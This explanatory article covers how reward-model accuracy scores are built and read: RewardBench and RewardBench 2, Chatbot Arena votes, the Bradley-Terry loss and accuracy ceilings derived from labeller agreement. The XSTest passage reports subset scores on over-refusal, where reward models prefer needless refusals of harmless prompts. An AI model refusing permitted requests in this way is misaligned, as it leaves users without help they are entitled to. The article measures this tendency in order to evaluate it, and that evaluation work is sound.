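# How to read a reward model's accuracy score: curated test pairs and naturally noisy ones

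## What the accuracy score measures and why the same model gets two very different ones

A reward model reads a request and an answer and returns a score, which should be higher for answers that people would prefer. Developers of chat assistants use these scores in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the stage of training in which a language model learns to write answers people like, and to sort or filter answers that a language model has already written. Most reward models are themselves language models, with a layer that outputs a single score in place of the one that predicts the next word.

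The usual measure of a reward model is its accuracy, which is how often it gives the higher score to the answer that a person or a curator marked as better. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) introduced the first public benchmark for this, RewardBench, in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*. It has four new sections and a fifth made of older test sets. The best open model in their results, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, has 8 billion parameters and scored as follows.

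| Section of RewardBench | Number of pairs | ArmoRM's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | 96.9 |
| Chat Hard | 456 | 76.8 |
| Safety | 740 | 92.2 |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | 97.3 |
| Prior Sets (older human-preference tests) | about 17,200 | 74.3 |
| Overall | | 89.0 |

Every row uses the same model and the same way of counting, so the scores differ only because the pairs do. A reader who saw only the Chat figure would think predicting human preference was nearly solved, but the figure for the older sets would suggest it was about half solved.

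Lambert and colleagues gave the older sets half the weight of each other section, citing their noise and lack of clearly defined tasks, which tilts the overall score towards the curated pairs. ArmoRM's 74.3 on the older sets is an unweighted average of four scores: 69.7 on Anthropic's Helpful data, 87.8 on a small Anthropic set called HHH, 74.7 on the Stanford Human Preferences data and 65.0 on OpenAI's summarization comparisons. HHH counts as much as the summarization set, although it has 221 pairs and the summarization set has 9,000. If every pair counted equally, ArmoRM would score about 68 percent on the older sets.

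Newer models score higher but show the same gap. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) list ArmoRM at 90.4 on RewardBench and 60.6 on a set of votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. Their own 8-billion-parameter model did better on both tests, with 96.4 and 77.3, but its scores were still 19 points apart.

### How a reward model learns from pairs

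A reward model's accuracy score is based on preference pairs. Each pair has a prompt and two answers, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Curated pairs are built or filtered so that one answer is better for a checkable or widely agreed reason, such as a correct program paired with the same program containing a bug. Natural pairs are ordinary model answers that a person compared, usually once, with the close and disputed cases left in. An example is two competent letters of complaint, one of which a reader happened to like more.

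Most reward models learn from such pairs through a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. It turns two scores into a probability. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of answers A and B to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Dividing top and bottom by exp(r(A)) gives 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))), so the probability depends only on the difference between the scores, often called the margin. If the chosen answer scores 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5, the margin is 1.5, and the formula gives the chosen answer an 82 percent chance of being preferred.

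Training then adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair the penalty, or loss, is

loss = log(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen)))

With the scores above, the loss is 0.20. If the two scores were swapped, the loss would be 1.70, and if they were equal, it would be 0.69. After each batch of pairs, training adjusts the model's parameters slightly to lower the loss, which raises the scores of chosen answers and lowers those of rejected ones. How strongly each pair changes its scores is proportional to the probability the model gave to the wrong outcome, which is 0.18 with the scores above and 0.82 with them swapped. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin hardly affect it.

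Adding the same constant to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the differences between them, so it doesn't change the loss. This means that a score of 3 is neither good nor bad in itself, and that training on pairs gives no reason to compare scores across prompts. When the model fits the data well, though, the margin between two answers' scores is the logarithm of the odds that a person would prefer the first answer. If 60 percent of people prefer the first answer, the margin is about 0.4, and if 95 percent do, it is about 2.9.

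ArmoRM follows this recipe only in part. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) started with an existing Bradley-Terry reward model, froze its main body, and fitted a layer on top that predicts ratings on 19 qualities, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. The score is a weighted sum of these ratings. A second small network, this one trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, sets the weights based on the prompt, so that safety counts for more when the prompt is a dangerous request than when it is a mathematics problem.

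The Bradley-Terry parent scored 83.6 overall on RewardBench, 5.4 points below the redesigned model. All of the gain came from Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning. The parent was slightly better on Chat (99.4 against 96.9) and level or slightly better on the older human-preference sets (74.9 against 74.3). The redesign therefore raised the overall score without helping someone who wanted a model that agrees with ordinary human comparisons.

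### Accuracy counts order and ignores size

To compute accuracy, the tester runs the reward model on the chosen and rejected answers separately. Accuracy is the fraction of pairs in which the chosen answer gets the higher score. Some testers first drop the pairs that people could not decide. For example, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the Chatbot Arena test mentioned above, left out every comparison in which the voter declared a tie.

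The count does not reflect the size of the margin. Two hypothetical reward models, tested on the same four pairs, show what information this leaves out.

| | Margin of model A | Margin of model B |
|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | +3.0 | +0.1 |
| Pair 2 | +2.5 | +0.1 |
| Pair 3 | +4.0 | +0.2 |
| Pair 4 | −0.1 | −5.0 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% |
| Average loss | 0.22 | 1.72 |

Model A scores the two answers far apart when it ranks them correctly and almost the same when it ranks them wrongly. Model B scores them almost the same when it ranks them correctly and far apart in the one pair it gets wrong. Their accuracies are equal because accuracy ignores the margin, but the training loss uses it and is almost eight times as high for B.

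Real models differ in scale as well. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for examining the internals of reward models, reports that ArmoRM and an older Skywork model reached 94.2 and 93.5 percent accuracy on a curated set of pairs. Their rewards were on scales about two orders of magnitude apart, 0.02 to 0.10 units for ArmoRM and 4 to 10 for Skywork. This difference is harmless in itself because the unit of a score is arbitrary, but a reader couldn't infer it from the accuracies.

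The labels also often omit how much better the preferred answer is. Wang and colleagues point out that the makers of some preference datasets converted ratings on a five-point scale into pairs. A pair of answers rated 5 and 1 then gets the same label as a pair rated 3 and 2, and accuracy counts an error on either pair equally.

A few tests also take into account the size of the gap between scores. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the successor to RewardBench, has a section called Ties with questions that have several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be wider than the gaps among the right ones. Suppose red, green and blue score 2.4, 2.2 and 2.0, and the best wrong answer scores 1.9. The model would get full marks for plain accuracy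 but not for Ties, because red and blue are 0.4 apart while blue is only 0.1 above the wrong answer.

### What guessing would score

A model that assigned scores at random would rank half of all pairs correctly, so the useful range of pairwise accuracy runs from 50 to 100. ArmoRM's 96.9 on Chat is about 94 percent of the way from 50 to 100. Its 74.3 on the older sets is 49 percent of the way, and its 60.6 on the Chatbot Arena votes is only 21 percent.

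Scores can also fall below the 50 percent expected from random guessing. The reward model Starling-RM-7B-alpha got 23.9 percent on one group of adversarial pairs in RewardBench. It had evidently learned to favour something that the wrong answers in that group had more of.

Most of RewardBench 2 uses another format. Each prompt comes with four answers, one right and three wrong, and the reward model must give the right one the highest score. Guessing now succeeds 25 percent of the time. The task is also harder for a model that does better than guessing, because it must score the right answer above all three wrong ones. If it succeeds in each comparison with probability 0.9, and its errors are independent, it succeeds in all three with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 percent. In that case, the change of format alone would lower the model's accuracy from 90 to 73 percent.

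Cubing the accuracy assumes that the three comparisons are independent, but they all involve the correct answer, so a model that scores that answer low may get all three comparisons wrong. For random guessing, cubing 0.5 gives 12.5 percent, while the true rate of picking the correct answer out of four is 25 percent. If a model is 90 percent accurate on each comparison, its accuracy on four answers can be anywhere from 70 percent, if no two errors fall on the same prompt, to 90 percent, if the errors always occur together.

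Malik and colleagues found that models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original. Liu and colleagues report that ArmoRM fell from 90.4 to 66.5. The right answer must now score higher than three wrong ones instead of one, and cubing 0.904 to reflect this gives about 74 percent. The change of format could therefore account for perhaps two thirds of the fall, and the harder questions for the rest. This estimate is rough because both totals average dissimilar sections and the Ties section has its own scoring rule, but it is enough to show that the two scores aren't on the same scale. Correcting for guessing doesn't make them comparable either. By the same cubing, 90 percent on pairs corresponds to 73 percent on four answers, but the first is 80 percent of the way from chance to perfect and the second is 64 percent.

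### What people want the score to tell them

According to Frick and colleagues, the real test of a reward model is whether it leads to a good language model after training. Checking this directly means training a new language model and having people judge it, which costs too much to repeat for every candidate reward model. Accuracy on test pairs is a cheaper substitute, and it has to stand in for performance in at least three different uses. In each use, the language model that the scores help train or filter is called the policy.

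In **best-of-n** sampling, the policy writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees the one with the highest score. The policy does not change. Malik and colleagues used 16 answers per prompt. Only the order of the scores matters, as in accuracy, but the reward model has to pick the best of 16 answers by the same model, and a test made of pairs may not include that kind of choice.

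**Proximal policy optimization (PPO)** is a reinforcement learning method. The policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm changes the policy's parameters in small steps to make high-scoring answers more likely. The cycle then repeats with new answers. A penalty usually limits how far the policy drifts from its starting point, so the size of the scores matters. Halving every score doesn't change accuracy or best-of-n, but it doubles the penalty's relative strength unless the developer rescales the rewards.

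Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without using a separate reward model during training. It raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the policy's starting version. Researchers can still use a reward model beforehand to make the pairs. Frick and colleagues had a language model write 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, then ranked the answers by reward model score. They used the top answer as the chosen one and took the rejected one from a random place in the ranking.

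A chatbot trained with DPO can also serve as a reward model. Its implicit reward for an answer is the logarithm of how much more probable that answer has become since training began, so testers can compute an accuracy for any DPO-trained chatbot whose starting version is available. Lambert and colleagues did this for many of them. Tulu 2 DPO 70B, a large chatbot from the Allen Institute for AI, scored 97.5 on Chat, slightly above ArmoRM, but only 52.8 on the older human-preference sets, where random guessing would score about 50.

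### Questions to ask before trusting a score

1. How did the testers choose the pairs, and who or what decided which answer was better? ArmoRM's two figures come from pairs with very different histories.
2. How high could any model score on these labels? Where people disagree about the better answer, even an excellent judge will miss some of the recorded choices, and 74 may be closer to the limit than it looks.
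3. How large is the difference in quality between the two answers? A test full of lopsided pairs gives high marks to models that could not separate two good answers.
4. Could something other than judgement have raised the score, such as test pairs in the training data, a preference for long answers, or wrong labels that the model has learned to reproduce?
5. What have scores on this test predicted about the resulting language model, and for which of the three uses?
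6. What does training depend on that accuracy leaves out? The size of the margins is one candidate.
7. When two reward models differ by a point or two, is the difference real, and what test would separate them better? On the 358 pairs of the Chat section, a single pair moves the result by 0.28 points.

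## How the test pairs were chosen and labelled

People who build curated pairs usually plan which answer will be better, for example by taking one answer from a strong chatbot and the other from a weak one, and then check the pairs by hand. In a natural pair, the answer labelled better is the one a person chose. A reward model that gets a curated pair wrong has probably missed something a checker could point to, while an error on a natural pair means that the model's ranking differs from the choice of one person, who may or may not have had a good reason.

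### RewardBench

Lambert and colleagues assembled the 2,985 pairs in RewardBench's four curated sections mostly from existing tests of chatbots.

| Subset | Pairs | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Chat* | | | |
| AlpacaEval Easy | 100 | GPT-4 Turbo | Alpaca 7B |
| AlpacaEval Length | 95 | Llama 2 Chat 70B | Guanaco 13B |
| AlpacaEval Hard | 95 | Tulu 2 DPO 70B | Davinci003 |
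| MT-Bench Easy | 28 | GPT-4's rating: 10 | GPT-4's rating: 1 |
| MT-Bench Medium | 40 | GPT-4's rating: 9 | GPT-4's rating: 2 to 5 |
| *Chat Hard* | | | |
| MT-Bench Hard | 37 | GPT-4's rating: 7 or 8 | GPT-4's rating: 5 or 6 |
| LLMBar Natural | 100 | Better answer from an existing test | Worse answer |
| LLMBar Adversarial (four groups) | 319 | Follows the instruction | Answers a slightly different instruction, or is deliberately unhelpful |
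| *Safety* | | | |
| Refusals (dangerous and offensive) | 200 | Refusal from GPT-3.5 | Harmful answer from an uncensored model |
| Do Not Answer | 136 | Harmless reply | Harmful reply |
| XSTest Should Refuse | 154 | Refusal | Harmful help |
| XSTest Should Respond | 250 | Helpful answer | Needless refusal |
| *Reasoning* | | | |
| PRM Math | 447 | Reference solution | Wrong solution from a model |
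| HumanEvalPack (six programming languages) | 984 | Working code | Code with a bug |

AlpacaEval is an automatic test in which a language model compares a chatbot's answers with those of a reference model. GPT-4 Turbo won 97.7 percent of its comparisons, and Alpaca 7B, a small early chatbot, won 26.5 percent. Lambert and colleagues paired the two chatbots' answers on the assumption that GPT-4 Turbo's would be better, then checked each pair. For the Length subset, they chose two models with very different win rates but similar average answer lengths (1,790 and 1,774 characters), so that a reward model could not succeed just by choosing the longer answer. Even the Hard subset pairs a model that won 95 percent of its comparisons with one that won 50 percent.

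For the MT-Bench subsets, the labels began as GPT-4's ratings of chatbots' answers. Lambert and colleagues read the answers and threw out about a tenth of them. They found that very low ratings often went to gibberish or repetitive text, so the 28 Easy pairs test little more than whether a reward model can recognise a broken answer. The two answers in a Hard pair differ mostly in style, such as length, and the checkers kept GPT-4's ranking if they could see a reason for it, so the labels on these 37 pairs partly reflect GPT-4's preferences even though the pairs are curated.

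LLMBar is a collection of trick questions designed to fool language models acting as judges. It has four adversarial groups. In the first, the rejected answer responds to a similar instruction from elsewhere in the collection, and in the second, it responds to a similar instruction that GPT-4 wrote. The third contains answers that GPT-4 made unhelpful on request, and people wrote the fourth by hand. The wrong answer often reads as well as the right one. ArmoRM scored 93.0 percent on LLMBar Natural and between 66.0 and 77.2 percent on the adversarial groups, although all the pairs belong to the same section, Chat Hard.

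Some XSTest prompts in the safety pairs contain alarming words but are harmless, and a good reward model should prefer an answer to a refusal. Others ask for real harm, and it should prefer the refusal. UltraRM-13b ranked 94.8 percent of the Should Respond pairs and 66.2 percent of the Should Refuse pairs correctly, while Qwen1.5-14B-Chat scored 41.6 and 80.5 percent. Checking whether a reward model favours refusals too much therefore requires the subset scores. The researchers left out 46 of the 200 prompts that a chatbot should refuse, because no model had complied with them and the researchers couldn't reasonably write harmful answers themselves.

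In the programming pairs, the working and the faulty code often differ by only one or two tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes. The labels for these pairs are almost certainly correct. The mathematics pairs also have reliable labels, but the chosen answer is always the reference solution and the rejected one always comes from a language model. A reward model might therefore prefer the chosen answer from style alone, whether or not the mathematics is right. Lambert and colleagues acknowledge that the format of the reasoning pairs could allow this kind of shortcut. They gave mathematics half of the Reasoning score, even though it has fewer than a third of the pairs, because they wanted it to count as much as programming.

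Lambert and colleagues told the people who checked the pairs not to skip hard choices, since skipping them would make the test too easy. Checkers often rejected pairs in which both answers were wrong, and they preferred a smaller test to one with contradictory labels. The resulting test has no ties. Lambert and colleagues list the lack of human preference data as a limitation, because for most subsets a partly automatic procedure produced the label and a researcher confirmed it.

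### RewardBench 2

Most of RewardBench's prompts were already public, and chatbot developers used many of them to test their models. Malik and colleagues wanted new ones for RewardBench 2. About 70 percent of their prompts come from unreleased conversations in WildChat, a project that collects chats with language models from people who consent. The researchers started with about 3,000 prompts, kept 1,865, and checked that none overlapped with twenty widely used tests of language models. They took answers from 20 models and added some written by people. The method for deciding which answers are right is different in each of the six domains.

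- Factuality (475 prompts): The researchers collected ordinary answers, and others from models that they had told to make subtle factual errors. Two language models judged each answer independently, and an answer received a label only if both agreed on whether it was accurate. The researchers then spot-checked the results. One rejected answer about cricket claims that each team in a Test match plays at least four innings.
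- Precise Instruction Following (160 prompts): They added a rule to a real prompt, such as "Answer without the letter u", and used a short program called a verifier function to check whether each answer obeyed it. They also checked by hand that the answer that followed the rule had not become worse in other ways.
- Math (183 prompts): They had models attempt each problem and used a majority vote to find likely right and wrong answers. They then checked every item by hand, because programs that pick out the final answer from a solution are unreliable.
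- Safety (450 prompts): They combined one answer that declines a request with three that comply, graded with written criteria and GPT-4o, and checked all of them by hand. They tried to avoid requests on which users would disagree about what a chatbot should do.
- Focus (495 prompts): A language model rewrote each prompt slightly, and answers to the rewritten prompts became the rejected ones. For a question about the arguments for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, one rejected answer discusses the environmental effects.
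- Ties (102 prompts): The researchers wrote these questions, each of which has several right answers, with help from AI models.

These labels are not equally reliable. A verifier function can hardly be wrong about whether an answer contains the letter u, but two language models can make the same mistake and agree on a false statement. In the Focus domain, Malik and colleagues checked the method rather than every item, so the labels depend on the rewritten prompts having made the answers worse. A reader who finds a surprising result in one domain should check how its labels were made before drawing conclusions about the reward model.

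The best reward model in the results, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 84.1 overall, with 98.4 percent on Focus and 66.3 percent on Precise Instruction Following. The overall score is the plain average of the six domains, so the 160 instruction-following prompts together count as much as the 495 Focus prompts.

*RewardEval*, an ICLR 2026 poster, has the same abstract as *RewardBench 2* except for the benchmark's name. It describes the same study, so its results don't independently confirm those of *RewardBench 2*.

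### Helpful and harmless conversations, summaries and Reddit votes

Natural pairs came earlier, because developers needed them to train reward models and kept some aside for testing. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected Anthropic's helpful and harmless (HH) data for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Crowdworkers talked with the company's language models and, at each turn, indicated which of two answers they preferred and how strongly. Each label is therefore the choice of one person, who was also the user in the conversation. In the harmless half, the crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful answers.

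For *Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020), paid labellers at OpenAI compared two summaries of the same Reddit post. Neither dataset has a label for a tie, so even when the labeller could barely tell two summaries apart, one is marked as chosen and the other as rejected.

Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022) introduced the Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) data in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*. They paired comments on the same Reddit post and used readers' votes to decide which was better, so no one compared the two side by side. Many people contribute to each label, but they vote for their own reasons, and a joke can get more votes than a careful answer. Lambert and colleagues filtered the SHP test pairs to widen the gap between the two comments' ratings, expecting this to make the pairs easier for reward models. The answers in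 RewardBench's 1,741 SHP pairs are natural, but the filtering removed some of the close cases, so a score on these pairs can't be treated as a score on the full data.

The harmless half of the HH data allows an unusually direct comparison between natural and curated pairs, because RewardBench has a Safety section. ArmoRM scored 92.2 percent on Safety and 58.8 on Anthropic's harmless pairs. FsfairX, the reward model that Wang and colleagues built ArmoRM on, scored 87.8 and 48.4. In the curated pairs, one answer is usually a refusal and the other gives harmful help. In Anthropic's pairs, both answers came from an assistant under provocation, and they may both be harmful or both harmless. When neither answer is a refusal, being able to recognise refusals does little to help a reward model choose between them.

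A reward model's score also depends on who labelled the test pairs. Lambert and colleagues tested reward models and judges against two sets of labels for MT-Bench answers, one from GPT-4 and one from people. GPT-4o, a later model from the same company, agreed with the GPT-4 labels 84.7 percent of the time and with the human labels 72.0 percent of the time. ArmoRM had a smaller gap, agreeing with the GPT-4 labels 73.2 percent of the time and with the human labels 67.8 percent. If a benchmark's labels come from a language model, a high score may partly mean that the reward model shares the language model's preferences.

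### Chatbot Arena votes

Frick and colleagues built Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) in 2024 because they distrusted both labels from language models and answers that someone had made worse on purpose. They argue that artificial errors look different from the ones language models make on their own, which a reward model encounters in training. Malik and colleagues made the opposite choice for RewardBench 2, because human preferences are subjective and a test based on them turns one group's taste into a target. Both objections are reasonable. Building a chatbot that people enjoy using requires votes, but building one that gives correct answers requires labels that don't depend on who voted.

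PPE also has a set of answers whose correctness can be checked, but its natural pairs come from Chatbot Arena. There, the person who asked the question judges the answers, and each pair gets one vote.

Frick and colleagues drew 50,000 of these comparisons at random, weighted so that each of 20 chatbots would appear equally often. They removed duplicates, personal information and harmful conversations, then sampled 16,038 of the comparisons that remained. The votes come from 6,120 people, fewer than three each on average, so one person's taste is unlikely to dominate. About 55 percent of the prompts are in English, and the rest span more than a hundred other languages. The researchers chose popular, highly ranked chatbots that had already gone through RLHF because they expected those chatbots' answers to be harder for reward models to compare.

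Because Frick and colleagues drop the ties, the accuracy figure comes from fewer than 16,038 votes, and the test is somewhat easier than the full set of comparisons. A reward model is not penalized for giving very different scores to two answers that the voter found equally good.

They also say that the large number of votes reduces the effect of noise in individual labels. This is true when the votes are averaged, as in a ranking of the 20 chatbots, because mistakes in different directions cancel out. For pairwise accuracy, more votes only make the measurement more precise, because even a very good reward model will still get unpredictable votes wrong half the time.

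Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B had the lowest accuracy of the reward models in the PPE results, at 56.6 percent. But when Frick and colleagues used its scores to rank the 20 chatbots, the ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with the ranking from human votes (1 would mean the same order). The model predicted individual votes badly, but its scores still favoured the better chatbots on average.

### What Prior Sets combines

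HHH, one of the four sets in RewardBench's Prior Sets section, is curated. Anthropic researchers compiled it to test whether a model prefers helpful, honest and harmless answers, so the usual description of Prior Sets as human-preference data isn't quite right.

The reward models FsfairX and reward-model-Mistral-7B-instruct-Unified ("Unified" in the table) have almost the same average, but the mixture hides differences between them. The last two rows show the average recalculated from the scores above them.

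| | Pairs | Unified (%) | FsfairX (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | 6,192 | 70.3 | 71.7 |
| HHH | 221 | 89.6 | 86.0 |
| SHP (filtered) | 1,741 | 64.3 | 79.7 |
| OpenAI summaries | 9,000 | 73.2 | 62.3 |
| Prior Sets average | | 74.3 | 74.9 |
| Average without HHH | | 69.3 | 71.2 |
| Average with every pair counted equally | | 71.5 | 67.8 |

Removing HHH lowers Unified's average by five points, although HHH contains only about 1 percent of the pairs. Counting every pair equally reverses the order of the two models, because FsfairX's average depends largely on its SHP score and Unified does much better on summaries. Neither average is the correct one, and an average of four different tasks has no obvious use. The summary score is the relevant one for a developer who wants to train a summarizer.

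Lambert and colleagues also used judgement in choosing the sets, and they describe the choice as a process of elimination after they had evaluated many models. They left out Anthropic's harmless pairs because they thought the Safety section measured the same ability better, and the MT-Bench labels partly because developers might have trained on them. With the harmless pairs included, Unified would clearly lead FsfairX, with an average of 73.9 against 69.6.

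A reward model can also score higher on some of these sets because of its training data. UltraRM-13b and PairRM were trained on the training portions of the HH, SHP and summary data, while the Starling models were not. This seems to have helped more on some sets than on others. UltraRM-13b scored 75.8 on SHP, against 67.1 for Starling-RM-34B, but the two were almost level on Anthropic's helpful pairs (66.9 and 66.4). Training on the same source is legitimate as long as the test pairs are left out, but the resulting score is a weaker guide to how the reward model will do on other people's comparisons.

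### Reported accuracies

The table below compares high scores on each test with ArmoRM's. For HH, HHH, SHP, the summaries and the MT-Bench votes, the high score is the best of any model Lambert and colleagues tested. The high score on RewardBench 2 comes from Malik and colleagues, and the 2024 scores on Arena votes from Frick and colleagues. Liu and colleagues reported the 2025 scores on RewardBench and Arena votes, as well as ArmoRM's scores on RewardBench and RewardBench 2.

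| Test set | Basis of the label | High score (%) | Model and year | ArmoRM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Construction and hand checks | 96.4 | Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B, 2025 | 90.4 |
| RewardBench 2 (one right answer in four) | Different for each domain | 84.1 | Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B, 2025 | 66.5 |
| HHH | Researchers' judgement | 91.4 | GPT-4 Turbo as a judge, 2024 | 87.8 |
| Anthropic Helpful | One crowdworker | 75.7 | hh_rlhf_rm_open_llama_3b, 2024 | 69.7 |
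| Anthropic Harmless | One crowdworker | 72.3 | Unified, 2024 | 58.8 |
| OpenAI summaries | Paid labeller | 76.7 | reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2, 2024 | 65.0 |
| SHP (filtered) | Reddit votes | 80.9 | RM-Mistral-7B, 2024 | 74.7 |
| MT-Bench, human votes | Human judgement | 72.5 | Llama 3 70B Instruct as a judge, 2024 | 67.8 |
| Arena votes, best reward model in PPE | One visitor | 66.6 | Athene-RM-70B, 2024 | 60.6 |
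| Arena votes, best judge in PPE | One visitor | 68.6 | Group of language-model judges, 2024 | 60.6 |
| Arena votes, later result | One visitor | 77.3 | Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B, 2025 | 60.6 |

Some of the best results on natural pairs came from specialized models. The DeBERTa model that leads on summaries scored 33.8 percent on SHP and 22.8 percent on Chat Hard, both well below random guessing. The model that leads on Anthropic's helpful pairs has a name that refers to the HH data, and it scored 37.3 percent on Chat Hard. A developer choosing a general reward model would not pick either one, so their high scores overstate what a general model could do at the time.

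Models that score well on curated tests still tend to score well on natural ones. Across 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues had trained, scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.89 with accuracy on the Arena votes. This was high, though lower than the 0.97 correlation between RewardBench 2 and the original RewardBench. But the 17 models have similar origins, and models from different developers do not always follow the pattern. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, which had the lowest accuracy on the Arena votes, was twelfth in Malik and colleagues' list of leading models, with a RewardBench 2 score of 75.8.

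The accuracy of 2024's general reward models on natural pairs varied by dataset. Most of the leading models scored between 66 and 72 percent on Anthropic's helpful pairs, and several reached about 80 percent on the filtered SHP pairs. On the Arena votes, reward models in the PPE results ranged from 57 to 67 percent. The commonly quoted range of 65 to 75 percent was therefore about right for Anthropic's helpful pairs, too low for the filtered SHP pairs and too high for the Arena votes.

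Liu and colleagues reported 77.3 percent in 2025, almost 11 points above the best reward model in the PPE results, so 75 percent is no longer the top of the range even on Arena votes. But those votes concern chatbots from 2024 and earlier. Frick and colleagues say they can collect new votes at any time, and these would better test whether reward models have improved at comparing the answers that chatbots give in 2026.

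## Working out the highest score the labels allow

Suppose 75 out of every 100 people would prefer the first of two answers, and a test records the choice of one person picked at random. A reward model has no information about who was picked, so the best it can do is give the first answer the higher score. On pairs like this, it will match the recorded label 75 percent of the time. Averaging the best possible rate for each pair over the whole test gives the test's accuracy ceiling.

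Most natural pairs have only one label, so nobody knows how many people would have chosen each answer. But several research groups have had two or more people judge each pair in a sample, and their rate of agreement puts bounds on the highest score the labels allow.

### If every label is equally likely to be wrong

Call the answer that most qualified judges would choose the majority answer. The simplest assumption is that every label differs from it with the same probability, e, and that people judge independently. Two people then agree if both choose the majority answer, which has probability (1 − e)², or if both choose the other one, which has probability e². The agreement rate A is therefore

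A = (1 − e)² + e²

A model that always favoured the majority answer would match a share 1 − e of the labels, and no model could do better. Solving the equation for e gives

ceiling = 1 − e = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the company's crowdworkers about 63 percent of the time. With A = 0.63, 2A − 1 is 0.26, and its square root is about 0.51. That makes e about 0.245 and the ceiling about 75.5 percent.

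The ceiling is 12 points above the agreement rate because an unusual choice by either of two people can make them disagree. A model that always favours the majority answer makes no unusual choices, so it misses only when the labeller made one. A reward model can therefore match a person's label more often than another person does. On about 320 pairs, Anthropic's largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. On HHH, the small curated set, Bai and colleagues report 86 percent for their reward model and cite an average of 75 percent for people.

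### If people disagree more on some pairs than on others

Labellers disagree about some pairs much more than others. In one comparison published by Stiennon and colleagues, four labellers preferred one summary of a post about wedding planning and three preferred another. One summary gave the gist but misstated what the writer had doubts about, while the other was accurate but left out most of the post. Even an ideal model could match only four of those seven labels.

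To allow for this, let d be the majority answer's lead on a pair, meaning the share of people who would choose it minus the share who would choose the other. If people split 75 to 25, d is 0.5. For a single pair,

chance that two people agree = (1 + d²) / 2

best possible accuracy = (1 + d) / 2

Averaging over the test turns these into the agreement rate and the ceiling. Since d lies between 0 and 1, d² is never larger than d, so the ceiling can't be lower than the agreement rate. The average of d also can't exceed the square root of the average of d², which equals √(2A − 1). Together these give

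A ≤ ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

At 63 percent agreement, the ceiling is somewhere between 63 and 75.5 percent. At 73 percent, it is between 73 and 84.

The bottom of the range requires every pair to be either unanimous or evenly split. For 63 percent agreement, 26 percent of pairs would have to be unanimous and 74 percent evenly split, and a model would get all of the unanimous pairs and half of the others right. The top requires people to split in the same proportion on every pair, which is again the assumption of equal error.

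A more realistic case lies in between. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, assume that the quality of a model's answers to a prompt follows a bell curve, and that people are more likely to choose the better answer when the quality gap is wide. In their examples, 67.5 to 84.3 percent of the labels are correct. When 72.5 percent are correct, the same assumptions imply that two people would agree about 64 percent of the time, close to the rate at Anthropic. The ceiling would then be about 72 percent for 63 percent agreement and about 80 percent for 73 percent agreement.

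Sun and colleagues also point out that labels improve in the same way whether the labellers become more discerning or the answers become more varied. A ceiling therefore depends on both the particular pairs and the particular labellers, and it can't be applied to another test just because the task sounds similar.

### Measured agreement rates

The agreement rates below come from chatbot conversations and summaries. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) measured agreement among the labellers who produced OpenAI's training data and among a separate group who did not. *RMB* (2024), another benchmark for reward models, used students as judges. Each agreement rate is also the lowest possible ceiling. The last two columns show the ceiling under the bell-curve assumption and the highest possible ceiling.

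| Who judged the same pairs | Agreement (%) | Ceiling, bell curve (%) | Highest possible ceiling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues: researchers and crowdworkers | 63 | 72 | 75.5 |
| Stiennon and colleagues: labellers, news summaries | 66.9 | 75 | 79 |
| Same project: labellers, Reddit summaries | 72 to 73 | 80 | 83 to 84 |
| Same project: researchers, Reddit summaries | 73 ± 4 | 80 | 84 |
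| Same project: labellers and researchers, Reddit summaries | 77 ± 2 | 84 | 87 |
| Ouyang and colleagues: training labellers | 72.6 ± 1.5 | 80 | 84 |
| Same project: separate group | 77.3 ± 1.3 | 84 | 87 |
| *RMB*: students, helpfulness | 70 | 78 | 82 |
| Same benchmark: students, harmlessness | 86 | 90 | 92 |

Anthropic's 63 percent is the least certain of these. It comes from about 320 pairs, so sampling error alone could put the true rate anywhere from 58 to 68 percent, and the highest possible ceiling anywhere from 70 to 80 percent. Bai and colleagues also suspected the sample was unrepresentative, because their reward model was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set. They had removed the pairs on which the crowdworker expressed only the weakest preference, so a lack of very close pairs can't explain the low rate.

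The 63 percent figure also measures agreement between two different groups, crowdworkers and researchers. If crowdworkers share habits that researchers don't, they will agree with each other more often than with researchers, and a model trained on their labels can learn those habits. For example, crowdworkers often chose answers with broken web links because they weren't expected to check facts. The ceiling for predicting crowdworkers' choices could therefore be above 75.5 percent, though the ceiling for predicting researchers' choices might not be.

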